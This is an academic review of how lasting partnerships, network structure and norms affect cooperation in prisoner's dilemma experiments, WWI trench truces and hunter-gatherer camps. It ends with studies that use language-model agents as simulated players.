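Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, built an experiment as close as they could to Nowak and May's grid model. They placed 169 students from a Madrid university on a virtual 13-by-13 grid with opposite edges joined. Each student had eight neighbours and made one choice per round that applied to all eight. For each neighbour, a student earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing if the neighbour defected.

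The students kept the same neighbours for 47 rounds. A program then reshuffled their neighbours every round for 60 rounds, after which they had new permanent neighbours for 58 rounds. Cooperation began above 50 percent and fell for about 25 rounds. During the reshuffling it stayed around 20 percent. When neighbours became permanent again it rose to 32 percent, evidently because some students thought it worth trying to cooperate with lasting neighbours, but it soon fell back to roughly its earlier level.

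Two years later, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,229 students from 42 Spanish high schools. They put 625 students on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network where students had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Earlier simulations had suggested that uneven networks would be especially good for cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, give the average rates:

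| Network | Same neighbours | Neighbours reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% |

The shape of the network made little difference to cooperation. Keeping the same neighbours seems to have raised cooperation by about eight percentage points, but the order of the two phases makes this comparison unreliable. All the students played 51 rounds with permanent neighbours, then 59 with changing neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent in the first phase, so the early rounds raised that phase's average. The students had already seen cooperation decline when they began the second phase, and they cooperated little from the start.

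Other evidence suggests that much of the eight-point difference comes from the order of the phases. When Grujić and colleagues restored permanent neighbours after a reshuffled phase, cooperation rose only briefly. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) compared separate groups with permanent and reshuffled neighbours, 400 players in all, and found no significant difference in how much they cooperated or how they changed their behaviour.

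Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested the effect of clustering instead. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits others as well as themselves. Groups of 24 people played this game on one of five networks, in which every player had five neighbours. The networks ranged from separate cliques, where all of a player's neighbours were linked to one another, to a random network. The type of network had no significant effect on average contributions, which agrees with Cohen and colleagues' finding that clustering matters little. But the return on contributing may have been too low to sustain contributions on any of the networks, in which case the experiment could not have revealed a benefit from clustering.

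### One choice for all neighbours

Simulated agents in the context-preservation model play a separate game with each partner, so they can defect against one and cooperate with the others. People in the network experiments could not do this. Suppose a student on the larger grid has three neighbours who cooperate and one who defects. Defecting in response takes 10 points from the defector, but also 7 from each of the three cooperators. The cooperators see the defection but not the reason for it, because their screens do not show the student's other neighbours. If they retaliate, they also hurt their other neighbours, and defection spreads among people who were only trying to punish it.

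*Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (2016) points out that theoretical models of fixed networks typically assume one strategy towards all neighbours. The experiments are therefore a fair test of Nowak and May's model but a poor test of Cohen and colleagues' model. People who cooperated little on the Spanish grids might still cooperate with four lasting partners if they could respond to each one separately. The lasting pairs in Brussels could respond to each other directly and cooperated more, although they also had fewer partners and different payoffs.

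### Benefits and the number of neighbours

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) offered another explanation for the earlier failures, which was that most of the experiments had not met the b/c rule. The rule requires the ratio of benefit to cost to exceed the number of neighbours, k.

Rand and colleagues arranged people in a ring with the same number of neighbours on each side. Cooperating cost a player 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. Players again made one choice that applied to all their neighbours, and they could see what each neighbour chose and earned. In the first experiment, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when players kept their positions and declined when the program reshuffled them every round.

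The researchers recruited 1,163 people online for the second experiment. Players had two, four or six neighbours, the ratio was 2, 4 or 6, and each game lasted 15 rounds. In the three of the nine combinations that satisfy the rule, cooperation stopped falling in the second half of the game, while in the other six it kept falling. Reshuffling players every round made cooperation decline even in the three favourable combinations.

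This is better evidence than the Spanish experiments provide that keeping the same neighbours can help people cooperate on a network, because separate groups played with fixed and with reshuffled neighbours. The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker. Once Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio itself, the difference in final-round cooperation between combinations that satisfied the rule and those that did not was only just statistically significant. Only one of the combinations that satisfied the rule had more than two neighbours.

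The derivation of the rule assumes that people copy successful neighbours, but the rule could also describe the behaviour of people who don't. When b/c is greater than k, one cooperating neighbour covers the full cost of cooperating. With two neighbours and b = 60, for example, a player pays 20 points to cooperate and gets 60 from a single cooperating neighbour. With six neighbours and b = 20, the player pays 60 and needs three cooperating neighbours to break even. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose points by it could therefore produce much the same pattern.

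The simulations in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017) support this doubt. The players learn from their own results and do not imitate anyone. Yet when they have two neighbours, they cooperate more on fixed networks than on reshuffled ones if the ratio is 6, but not if it is 2.

Some experiments met the condition and still found little cooperation. For games without a single cost and benefit, theorists replace b/c with

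(P + S − R − T) / (R + S − P − T).

The Spanish payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0 give an average benefit-to-cost ratio of 17/3, or about 5.7. This is below the number of neighbours in the 2010 experiment (eight) but above the number on the 2012 grid (four), where cooperation nevertheless fell to about 30 percent. Rand and colleagues reply, fairly, that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once. They also suggest that high-school students may experiment more than older players, but this is a guess.

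In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that give a ratio of 5 and had 144 people play on 4-by-4 grids, where each player had four neighbours. They expected 45 to 60 percent cooperation, but it fell from about 50 percent to about 30 percent within ten rounds. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts suggest the rule may need revising.

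Their result is weaker evidence against the simple rule than it looks, because the rule holds only when the population is much larger than k. For N players on a regular grid, the exact threshold under the same assumptions is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With 16 players and four neighbours each, this is 7, so a ratio of 5 was too low. On the 625-player grid the threshold is barely above 4, so population size cannot explain the earlier failure.

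| Experiment with fixed neighbours | Ratio of benefit to cost, or equivalent | Neighbours per player | Did cooperation hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.7 | 8 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.7 | 5 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 5.7 | 4 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, ratio above k | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, ratio not above k | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | No |
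| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5 | 4 | No |

Cooperation lasted only in experiments that met the condition, but it did not last in all of them. The rule may therefore be better at predicting where cooperation will fail than where it will last. In addition, all the experiments with lasting cooperation came from one research team, which used rings. The two other experiments that come closest to the condition used grids, and cooperation failed in both.

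### Choosing to leave

In most relationships outside the laboratory, people can stop dealing with a partner who treats them badly, which none of these players could do. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, let players change their links. They tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. Cooperation stayed high when players could change links often, but failed when they could do so only occasionally, as it did on fixed networks.

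The payoffs did not favour cooperation. According to the 2014 article by Rand and colleagues, the benefit was only twice the cost, and players began with more than three neighbours on average. Players also could not see what their neighbours earned. The experiment's success therefore does not depend on the b/c rule or on players copying the highest earner.

More frequent changes of partner helped cooperation in these experiments but harmed it in Cohen and colleagues' simulations, because the simulations replaced partners at random and cooperators were as likely to lose them as defectors. When people choose whom to leave, defectors lose partners and cooperators attract them, which creates assortment and gives people a reason to cooperate. Leaving also lets a player respond to one defector without harming anyone else, which isn't possible when a player must make the same choice towards all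 neighbours.

If players can choose their partners and mostly leave defectors, links between cooperators will last longer than other links, so the relationships that support cooperation can survive while others end. One could therefore predict little about cooperation in a real community from a high overall rate of turnover without also knowing why people left.

Being able to choose partners also seems to change how people respond to their current neighbours. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) report that when links could change, neighbours' behaviour had little influence on whether people switched to cooperation. They suggest that people surrounded by defectors may still cooperate to attract better partners. Selfishness still spread between neighbours, which they attribute to cooperators being willing to retaliate even when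 this leaves them worse off.

### Copying success or responding to cooperation

Grujić and colleagues tested whether the 169 students on their grid copied successful neighbours, as most of the simulated agents do. More than 70 percent of choices matched those of the most successful neighbour, but with only two possible choices, many would match by chance. When the researchers randomly rearranged the students on the grid a thousand times, keeping each student's sequence of choices, they found about as many matches. None of the students reported copying the most successful neighbour.

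The researchers also used the same grid and payoffs to simulate players who always copied the best scorer. Depending on the starting arrangement, these populations ended with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, but never with the roughly 20 percent that the students maintained.

The students' choices depended more on how many neighbours had cooperated and on what they had just done themselves. In the second phase with permanent neighbours, students who had just cooperated were more likely than not to do so again if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected seldom switched to cooperation, and were slightly less likely to switch when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found it on both of their networks, and also found that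 differences in earnings did not predict what students did next.

Not everyone was a conditional cooperator. Grujić and colleagues classified their 169 students separately in each phase:

| Type of player | First fixed phase | Reshuffled phase | Second fixed phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperates | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Conditional cooperator | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Always or mostly defects | 41 | 74 | 69 |

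This mixture can explain why permanent neighbours made so little difference. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), simulated populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators cooperated as much on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues treat their large experiment as a test of this prediction. Their results agree well with the simulation, except that it did not predict the slow decline in cooperation. They suspect cooperation declined because conditional cooperators gave up and became defectors.

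For fairness, the types of people on a network may matter more than its shape. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The researchers first identified people who strongly preferred fair offers. When these people occupied the best-connected positions on an uneven network, their neighbours made fairer proposals. The Spanish experiment assigned students to positions at random, so it could not reveal such an effect.

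Grujić and Lenaerts re-examined imitation in an experiment on 4-by-4 grids, where 80 people could see what their neighbours chose and earned, while 64 could see only the choices. Each additional point by which neighbours out-earned a player raised the player's odds of switching choices by nearly 7 percent when earnings were visible and by about 3 percent when they were hidden. The smaller effect probably arises because low earnings also reflect neighbours' defections, which everyone could see.

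This is evidence that other people's success affects behaviour, but not that players deliberately copied more successful players. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that people may have reacted emotionally to earning less. Their analysis treats every decision as an independent observation, although the decisions came from 144 people in nine sessions, so it probably overstates how certain the effect is. Total cooperation was similar whether or not earnings were visible, though one of their analyses found slightly less when they were.

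People may also want to do what is normal. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the results from the large Spanish experiment using a model in which players balance their own gain against conformity. Conditional cooperation and conformity both lead a person to cooperate more when others do, so choices alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

### How well simulated agents resemble people

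The Brussels counts allow a rough comparison with the agents in Cohen and colleagues' model. People with lasting partners cooperated, on average, 83 percent of the time after their partner had cooperated (p in the model) and 22 percent of the time after a defection (q). They were friendly and provocable, like agents with lasting partners. With changing partners, the averages were 34 and 26 percent, so people mostly defected and barely responded to what the last partner had done.

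The assumption that players adopt the best scorer's strategy has much less support, and the shadow of the adaptive future depends on it. But people who answer defection with defection can produce a similar result, since an exploiter's lasting partners soon stop cooperating. Lasting partnerships could therefore support cooperation among people for much the same reason as among simulated agents, even without imitation. People would also respond faster, because they can change their behavior within a relationship, while the agents change strategy only between games.

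The model's random errors poorly represent how people experiment with their choices. In the online experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5 percent of the time when the b/c condition held and 14 percent of the time when it did not. Defectors whose neighbours all defected tried cooperating about 16 percent of the time in both cases. People therefore seem less likely to abandon successful cooperation when the b/c condition holds, whereas the simulated agents changed at random at the same rate whether or not cooperation was succeeding. A simulation with a constant error rate may underestimate how stable cooperation can be among people in favourable conditions.

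The experiments reveal less about norms than about cooperation. The questionnaires in the two large Spanish experiments asked students how they had made their choices and whether they had considered their neighbours' actions, but not what they thought others expected of them. Such beliefs are essential to a norm in Bicchieri's account. Unlike people in lasting communities, anonymous players who interact for about an hour also have little chance to develop shared expectations, object when someone violates them or hear how someone has treated others.

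## Historical and field evidence on real norms

Soldiers, hunter-gatherers and legislators may deal with each other for months or years and have much more at stake than players in a laboratory. But researchers can seldom control who deals with whom in these groups, so they have to infer the causes of cooperation from records, interviews and comparisons between groups.

### Truces in the trenches

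Axelrod's main historical case is the Western Front in the First World War. Between major battles, soldiers on opposite sides often avoided killing each other. One British staff officer was astonished to see Germans walking about within rifle range while the British troops took no notice. The British, French and German high commands all wanted to stop this "live and let live" system.

Axelrod took his facts from a 1980 book by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had drawn on diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod, not Ashworth, interpreted the truces as a prisoner's dilemma, with opposing battalions of about a thousand men as the players. A battalion cooperates by shooting to miss and defects by shooting to kill.

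Axelrod argues that weakening the enemy helps a battalion survive if commanders later order a major battle in its sector, so shooting to kill is the better choice whether or not the other side shoots back (T > R and P > S). But both battalions prefer mutual restraint to mutual killing, in which both lose men for little relative gain (R > P). Units in most wars move on after they fight, but in the trenches the same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could make its restraint depend on the other's.

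The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody. Truces appeared in late 1914, once the lines had settled. Some probably began at mealtimes, because both sides fetched their rations at the same hour. Others began in rain too heavy for fighting and continued when the weather improved. Commanders court-martialled several soldiers for making open agreements, so later truces were mostly tacit. Neighbouring units copied the truces.

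Both sides showed they could retaliate. German snipers, for example, fired at cottage walls until they had cut a hole. If one side broke a truce, the other often replied with two or three times as much fire. Axelrod suggests that these exchanges usually died down because the side that had started them did not escalate further, and because many shots missed.

He blames the end of the truces on raids, in which between ten and two hundred men attacked the enemy's trenches. Soldiers could fake a patrol, and one unit kept a coil of German wire so it could send headquarters a piece whenever headquarters asked for proof. But nobody could fake a raid, because it had to produce prisoners or casualties. Headquarters also decided the size of retaliatory raids, so the battalions could no longer limit retaliation.

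Long contact between the same units fits Axelrod's theory best, but it was not continuous. About every eight days, a battalion changed places with another resting behind it. If both sides did this, a battalion faced the same opponents for only part of its time at the front. The truces survived because departing soldiers explained the local arrangements to their replacements.

In the simulations of Cohen and colleagues, partners stay together while their strategies change, whereas in the trenches new men treated the enemy the same way as the men they replaced. The truces are therefore a better example of Axelrod's earlier theory of repeated play than of context preservation. They also suggest that people can keep cooperation going through a change of partners by telling newcomers what to do, which the simulated agents cannot do.

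### Whether the game explains the truces

Northcott and Alexandrova agree that many details of the truces are consistent with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but deny that the game explains them. They point out that the facts are also consistent with the law of gravity, which nobody thinks explains the truces.

Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. He argued that whether a truce formed depended largely on the kind of unit involved. Elite units had different attitudes and incentives from ordinary ones, and truces formed overwhelmingly between ordinary units. Axelrod's game doesn't distinguish between the two. The raids can't explain the missing truces either, because most of the front already had none before raiding increased.

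Much of the behaviour also differed from Tit for Tat. Two Tit for Tat players would never break a truce, but soldiers often did, and firing three grenades in reply to one is not Tit for Tat either. Some truces ended for reasons unrelated to raids, such as tunnelling under enemy trenches. Infantrymen persuaded their own gunners to shell the opposing infantry, who would then press the gunners on their side to stop. A game between two battalions leaves out the four groups involved in this tactic and their different interests.

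Northcott and Alexandrova add that soldiers understood reciprocity without game theory. One soldier wrote a story in which British troops, under orders to raid, offer the Germans money and a stray dog in exchange for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans decline but hand over a dead body, which satisfies headquarters. Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the game revealed nothing new and drew attention away from important matters, such as how truces began and why most sectors had none.

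The statistician Andrew Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, doubts that the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma. Using the same history as Axelrod, he argues that holding fire immediately reduced a soldier's risk. He later wrote on the political science website Good Authority that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to shoot. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had made a similar objection in 1986. If they are right, R is greater than T, and a battalion facing a restrained enemy should hold its fire even if the two will never meet again. Axelrod would then not need repetition to explain the truces. Gelman and Basbøll (2014), in *When do stories work?*, credit Axelrod with reporting his sources so carefully that critics could use them against him.

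The disagreement depends partly on how long a move lasts. A soldier who fires at the enemy can expect return fire. If the return fire comes within the same move, it lowers the payoff for shooting, and holding fire is simply safer. If it counts as the enemy's next move, shooting may bring a gain at first and a larger loss later, as in Axelrod's game.

The soldiers' letters show that they thought about retaliation. One soldier wrote in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the enemy's ration wagons, but that the enemy would then do the same. This is good evidence of reciprocity, but it doesn't show that soldiers would have gained by shooting if the enemy had been unable to respond, which a prisoner's dilemma requires. Evidence about what battalions did just before leaving a sector for good would help settle this.

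The raids are the best reply to these objections. According to Axelrod, the British high command started them to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and did not realise that the raids would end the truces. The policy therefore resembles an experiment, in which an outside decision took away the battalions' control over their responses and the truces collapsed. Northcott and Alexandrova themselves favour the view that a cause explains an effect if changing the cause would change the effect.

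Axelrod's defenders could also say that elite units had different payoffs, perhaps because they valued aggression more. Mutual defection is also stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the absence of truces in most sectors does not contradict the theory.

This reply supports reciprocity more than it supports the prisoner's dilemma. The raids changed several things at once, since they also destroyed trust and created a desire for revenge. They did not separate the units that faced each other, so they cannot show how much long contact mattered. The points about elite units and multiple stable outcomes show only that the game can fit the facts once a historian has found them. Northcott and Alexandrova are therefore right that most of the explanation comes from Ashworth's history. The game is more useful for comparing the trenches with other settings, because it gives researchers a reason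 to look at how long the same opponents face each other.

### Cooperation among people who move often

*Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania change camps about six times a year on average. If people needed permanent partners, the Hadza should find it difficult to cooperate.

Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012), in *Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers*, studied 205 adults in 17 Hadza camps. Each played a public goods game with sticks of honey, and on average they contributed slightly more than half. The researchers then randomly shuffled the contributions among all the players a thousand times. The real contributions differed more between camps, and less within them, than the shuffled ones.

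People also resembled their friends in how much they contributed. The researchers let everyone give three more sticks of honey to campmates of their choice. For each extra stick a person had contributed in the game, the recipients of that person's gifts had contributed an extra 0.21 sticks on average. But people did not give more honey to generous contributors than to others, or name them more often as desired future campmates. Apicella and colleagues therefore ruled out a general preference for cooperators. They left open whether cooperators seek each other out or people influence those around them.

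To separate these explanations, researchers need to observe the same people more than once. *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith, Larroucau and Mabulla, 2018) reports results from four years between 2010 and 2016. The data cover 383 people in 56 camps, including 137 who played in more than one year. In every year, people in the same camp tended to contribute similar amounts.

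If cooperators had been choosing each other, generous people should have stayed generous, and people who contributed similar amounts should have been more likely to live together later. The researchers found little evidence of either. The best predictor of a person's contribution was the average contribution of their campmates that year. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* sums this up as group rules outweighing individual generosity.

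Local norms can easily explain this pattern if people who join a camp learn and follow what is usual there. Lasting partnerships seem a poorer explanation, because cooperation was still grouped by camp even though residents often changed. The finding also weakens the idea that cooperation is grouped because fixed types of people sort themselves into different camps.

But the Hadza results do not rule out context preservation. Hadza who move six times a year spend about two months in each camp. A period in the simulation is the time between an agent's chances to change strategy, and nobody knows how long that is for the Hadza. If people adjust their behaviour within days, a two-month partnership spans many periods. People who part may also live together again, since the census Apicella and colleagues used listed only 517 adults. And Hadza who join a new camp already know the reputations of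 those living there, unlike randomly chosen strangers in a simulation.

The results don't show that norms are responsible either, because reciprocity within a camp would also make campmates alike, as would a shared circumstance such as a shortage of honey nearby. Partner choice may still have some effect. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* cites later evidence that a preference for people known for generosity, such as successful hunters, affects who lives with whom. This could be true even if the Hadza don't seek out people who contribute a lot in a game, because someone known for sharing meat may not be especially generous with honey.

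### Measuring how long neighbours stay

In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Daniel Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) compared cooperation in more and less stable camps of the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, a comparison neither Hadza study made. The researchers recorded who lived in each camp on visits at least two months apart. A camp scored 1 for stability if its residents were all the same and 0 if they had all changed.

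In six camps, the researchers also asked households every day with whom they had shared food. They then estimated how strongly giving in one direction between two households went with giving in the other:

| Stability of camp | Number of families | Reciprocity between households | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 14 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 23 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 0.51 | 10 | 0.38 | No |
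| 0.38 | 13 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.21 | 6 | 0.52 | No |
| 0.12 | 9 | 0.53 | No |

The three reciprocal camps were more stable on average than the other three, at 0.57 compared with 0.28, although one of them was less stable than one of the others. They were also all larger, with at least 13 families each, while the others had at most 10. Size therefore distinguishes the two groups better than stability does, but six camps are too few to separate the effects of size and stability.

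The team therefore ran games in 18 camps, and had stability data for 11 of them. In one game, people received tokens worth a small cup of rice each and decided how many to keep and how many to give to particular campmates. People in stable camps gave much more. The statistical model predicts a difference of 68 percentage points between a camp whose residents never change and one whose residents all change. No camp was at either extreme, and across the observed range of stability, from 0.12 to 0.79, the predicted difference is about 45 points.

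In a second game, the tokens began on photographs of campmates, and players could get rice only by taking it from them. People took more in unstable camps. Outside the game, Agta in unstable camps still share food, but differently from those in stable camps. They use demand sharing, in which people take from whoever has more and the owner does not retaliate.

This is the most direct field evidence that lasting contact supports reciprocity, but it is a correlation. People may leave camps where others share little, in which case poor cooperation would cause the instability. The study also doesn't show whether people copied successful neighbours, as the simulated agents do. The ordinary shadow of the future may explain the result instead, with people giving more in stable camps because they expected their campmates to return the favour.

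### Trading pits and legislatures

Cohen and colleagues name trading pits and legislatures as places where cooperation survives changes of strategy or membership. They give no figures for how long particular partners there deal with each other, so the examples are not evidence that context preservation sustains the cooperation. To test this in a trading pit, a researcher would need records of who traded with whom, to check whether honest dealing was more common between regular partners. Traders can also hear how a colleague has treated others, so the test would have to separate the effect of lasting partnerships from that of reputation.

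Axelrod has historical figures on turnover in the United States Senate, but they count departing members rather than working relationships that end. A senator who stays will have about four fifths of the same colleagues after two years if turnover in that time is 20 percent, and about three fifths if it is 40 percent. But two senators may serve together for decades and seldom work with each other, while two others may meet every week on a committee. As with the Hadza, the figures also can't be compared with the simulation's replacement rates, because nobody knows how many of the model's periods there are in two years.

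Axelrod also had to explain how reciprocity began in a Congress that early observers described as treacherous, since a lone cooperator among defectors gains nothing. He suggested, only as a possibility, that the first cooperators may have been members who lodged together in Washington boarding houses in Jefferson's time, or members of the same state delegation. Either would be a real example of a small group whose members deal mostly with each other. Voting records could help test the idea by showing whether members who lodged together supported each other more often than members of the same party and region who lodged apart.

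Another test would be to study senators who have announced their retirement. If they helped colleagues only to get help in return, they should do less of it as their departure approaches, whereas if they followed a norm, they might continue for as long as colleagues expected it. The test would be imperfect, because a retiring senator may still want favours from former colleagues, but it would separate the two explanations better than turnover figures do.

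### What people expect of each other

In Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on what people believe about each other. When those beliefs change, people may stop following the norm, even if they still know the rule and would follow it again under other circumstances.

The trenches show why these beliefs matter. Soldiers who stop shooting in heavy rain behave alike without following a norm, because the rain alone explains what they do. By contrast, in one of Axelrod's examples, British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets when a salvo of shells arrived. It did no damage, but the British began to swear at the Germans. A German then climbed back onto his parapet, apologised, said he hoped nobody was hurt and blamed the Prussian artillery. His apology makes sense only if he thought the British expected restraint and saw the shelling as a breach.

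A simple record of behaviour, such as a count of shells fired, can also hide a norm. In one sector, the British fired a gun at seven every evening, always at the same spot. The Germans could set their watches by it, and a few crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Headquarters took such firing for aggression, but the enemy understood that it signalled a truce.

Axelrod concluded that long cooperation had changed the payoffs by making the two sides care about each other's welfare. Bicchieri similarly holds that people who follow a norm are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. His conclusion also limits what the original game can explain. Repetition may have helped a truce to begin, but by the time a soldier apologised for his own side's shells, he and his enemies were probably no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

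The hunter-gatherer studies provide less evidence about expectations. Honey contributions show what people in a Hadza camp did, but not what they thought others wanted them to do. Demand sharing among the Agta is more suggestive, because it depends on a general expectation that people with food will share it. If the people with food accept that expectation, they are following a norm of sharing without reciprocity. But they may give way only because they would rather lose the food than face a confrontation. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think campmates should do and what they believe others would think of someone who refused.

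### From a possible explanation to an actual one

The "existence proof" that Axelrod expects from a simulation can refute the claim that cooperation requires authority, friendship or foresight, because one counterexample is enough. But in a real group, several mechanisms may each be able to produce cooperation, and a simulation of one of them cannot show which one produced it.

Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, finds practically no successful empirical applications of simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in more than thirty years. Northcott and Alexandrova reach a similar conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma in general. They think Axelrod's study of the trenches is still the best-known detailed application because there are so few others. They also think laboratory experiments don't fill this gap, because behaviour depends heavily on context and may not carry over to the field.

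To show that context preservation sustained cooperation in a real group, researchers would first need to establish that the parts of this mechanism were present. They would need repeated records of who dealt with whom, estimates of what people could gain by cheating a cooperating partner, and evidence of when people changed their behaviour and whether they were copying more successful partners. If the claim is about a norm, they would also need to know what people expected of each other.

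They would then have to look for situations in which the rival explanations predict different results:

| What changes | If lasting partnerships sustain cooperation | If a local norm sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a group stay but get new partners | Cooperation falls | Cooperation continues |
| A person moves to a less cooperative group | The person changes after seeing what pays there | The person changes on learning what others do and expect |
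| People come to believe that others no longer expect cooperation | Little changes as long as partners still reciprocate | Cooperation falls |

The best evidence would come from partnerships that changed for reasons unrelated to how well people were cooperating. Otherwise, cooperation may be the cause of stable partnerships rather than their result, as it may be among the Agta. The regular rotation of battalions might provide such evidence. Axelrod does not compare how long opposing units had faced each other in quiet sectors and in violent ones. If army records show which battalions faced each other and for how long, a historian could test whether truces were more common after longer contact, comparing ordinary units only with each other. The same records might show whether a truce was more likely to survive a rotation when the departing battalion had time to brief the new one.

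## Populations of language-model agents

Researchers cannot rerun a war or assign families to camps, so some now use language models as players in simulated games. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The researcher describes the game in a prompt (the text the model responds to), asks for a move and reads it from the reply. The next prompt includes the result of that round.

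In the simulations of Axelrod and his colleagues, the researchers wrote every agent's rule or at least decided what form it could take, and they could look up any agent's p and q. A language-model agent's rule comes out of training instead, and researchers have to infer it from the agent's moves, as they do with people. The training text includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, much of it about Tit for Tat. An agent that returns cooperation may therefore be reproducing this literature, in which case its behaviour isn't independent evidence that reciprocity works.

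To make the game harder to recognise, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves green and brown, and Gao and Raffo called them blue and yellow. These labels hide the name of the game but leave its payoffs visible.

### Repeating the large Spanish experiment

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used nine language models with downloadable weights to repeat the experiment that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had run with high-school students. They kept the networks, the payoffs, the number of rounds and the original sequence of reshuffled neighbours. Each agent learned what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round, then made one choice that applied to all of them. The instructions closely resemble those for a human participant and include a 20-second limit for choosing a colour. They also describe the neighbours as human, which changed the agents' behaviour substantially.

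The nine models cooperated at very different rates on the grid. For the rest of the study the researchers used Llama 4, whose average was closest to the students'. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as theirs had. But a model picked from nine because it fits the grid data is bound to fit them fairly well, so the other three conditions are a better test. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

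| Condition | Students | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' average cooperation rates are within about nine percentage points of the students'. But individual agents' rates vary much less than the students' did, except on the uneven network with permanent neighbours, where the two spreads are similar. On the grid with permanent neighbours, the agents' spread is about what chance would produce. If 625 identical players each cooperated at random 29.1 percent of the time for 51 rounds, their rates would have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and the agents' was 6.9. Some students mostly cooperated and others mostly defected, whereas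 the agents all ran the same model on nearly the same instructions.

The agents also followed different rules from the students. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how likely each group was to cooperate, given a player's own last move and the share of neighbours who had cooperated. On the grid with permanent neighbours, the two groups' probabilities differed by an average of 39 percentage points after a player had cooperated and 22 points after a player had defected. After a defection, the agents' probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from the students' as the share of cooperating neighbours rose.

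Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of these figures closer to the students', but a large mismatch remained. Giving the agents backgrounds, such as being a high-school student or having a particular gender, made little difference.

The two populations therefore reached similar averages in different ways. A simulation that matches the human average might be good enough to forecast another session of the same experiment. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if the rules changed, for example if students could punish a neighbour, because that depends on how individuals respond.

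### Lasting and changing partners

Gao and Raffo tested whether language models cooperate less when their partners change, as the people in Brussels did. They used the Brussels payoffs and games of 100 rounds. The five models were much smaller than the leading systems, with about seven or eight billion parameters or a similar design.

Changing partners had roughly halved cooperation among people. Qwen 2.5 cooperated on every move whether or not its partners changed. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent when partners changed, and Falcon's also stayed above 87 percent. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28 to 50 percent.

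The two conditions differed in more than whether the partnership lasted, so these results do not show that the models are indifferent to lasting partnerships. With a lasting partner, both agents had a record of earlier rounds. In the other condition, the researchers told one agent that its opponent would change, gave it no history of a particular opponent and paired it with an agent that had no memory. Phi's higher cooperation could come from any of these changes. The results also seem to rest on one game per model and condition, which is very little for a model as variable as Phi.

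Pairing a model with a copy of itself can also hide how it responds to defection. Two Qwen agents that always cooperate never see a defection, so researchers can't tell whether they would retaliate. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, whether cooperators retaliated determined whether defectors could spread.

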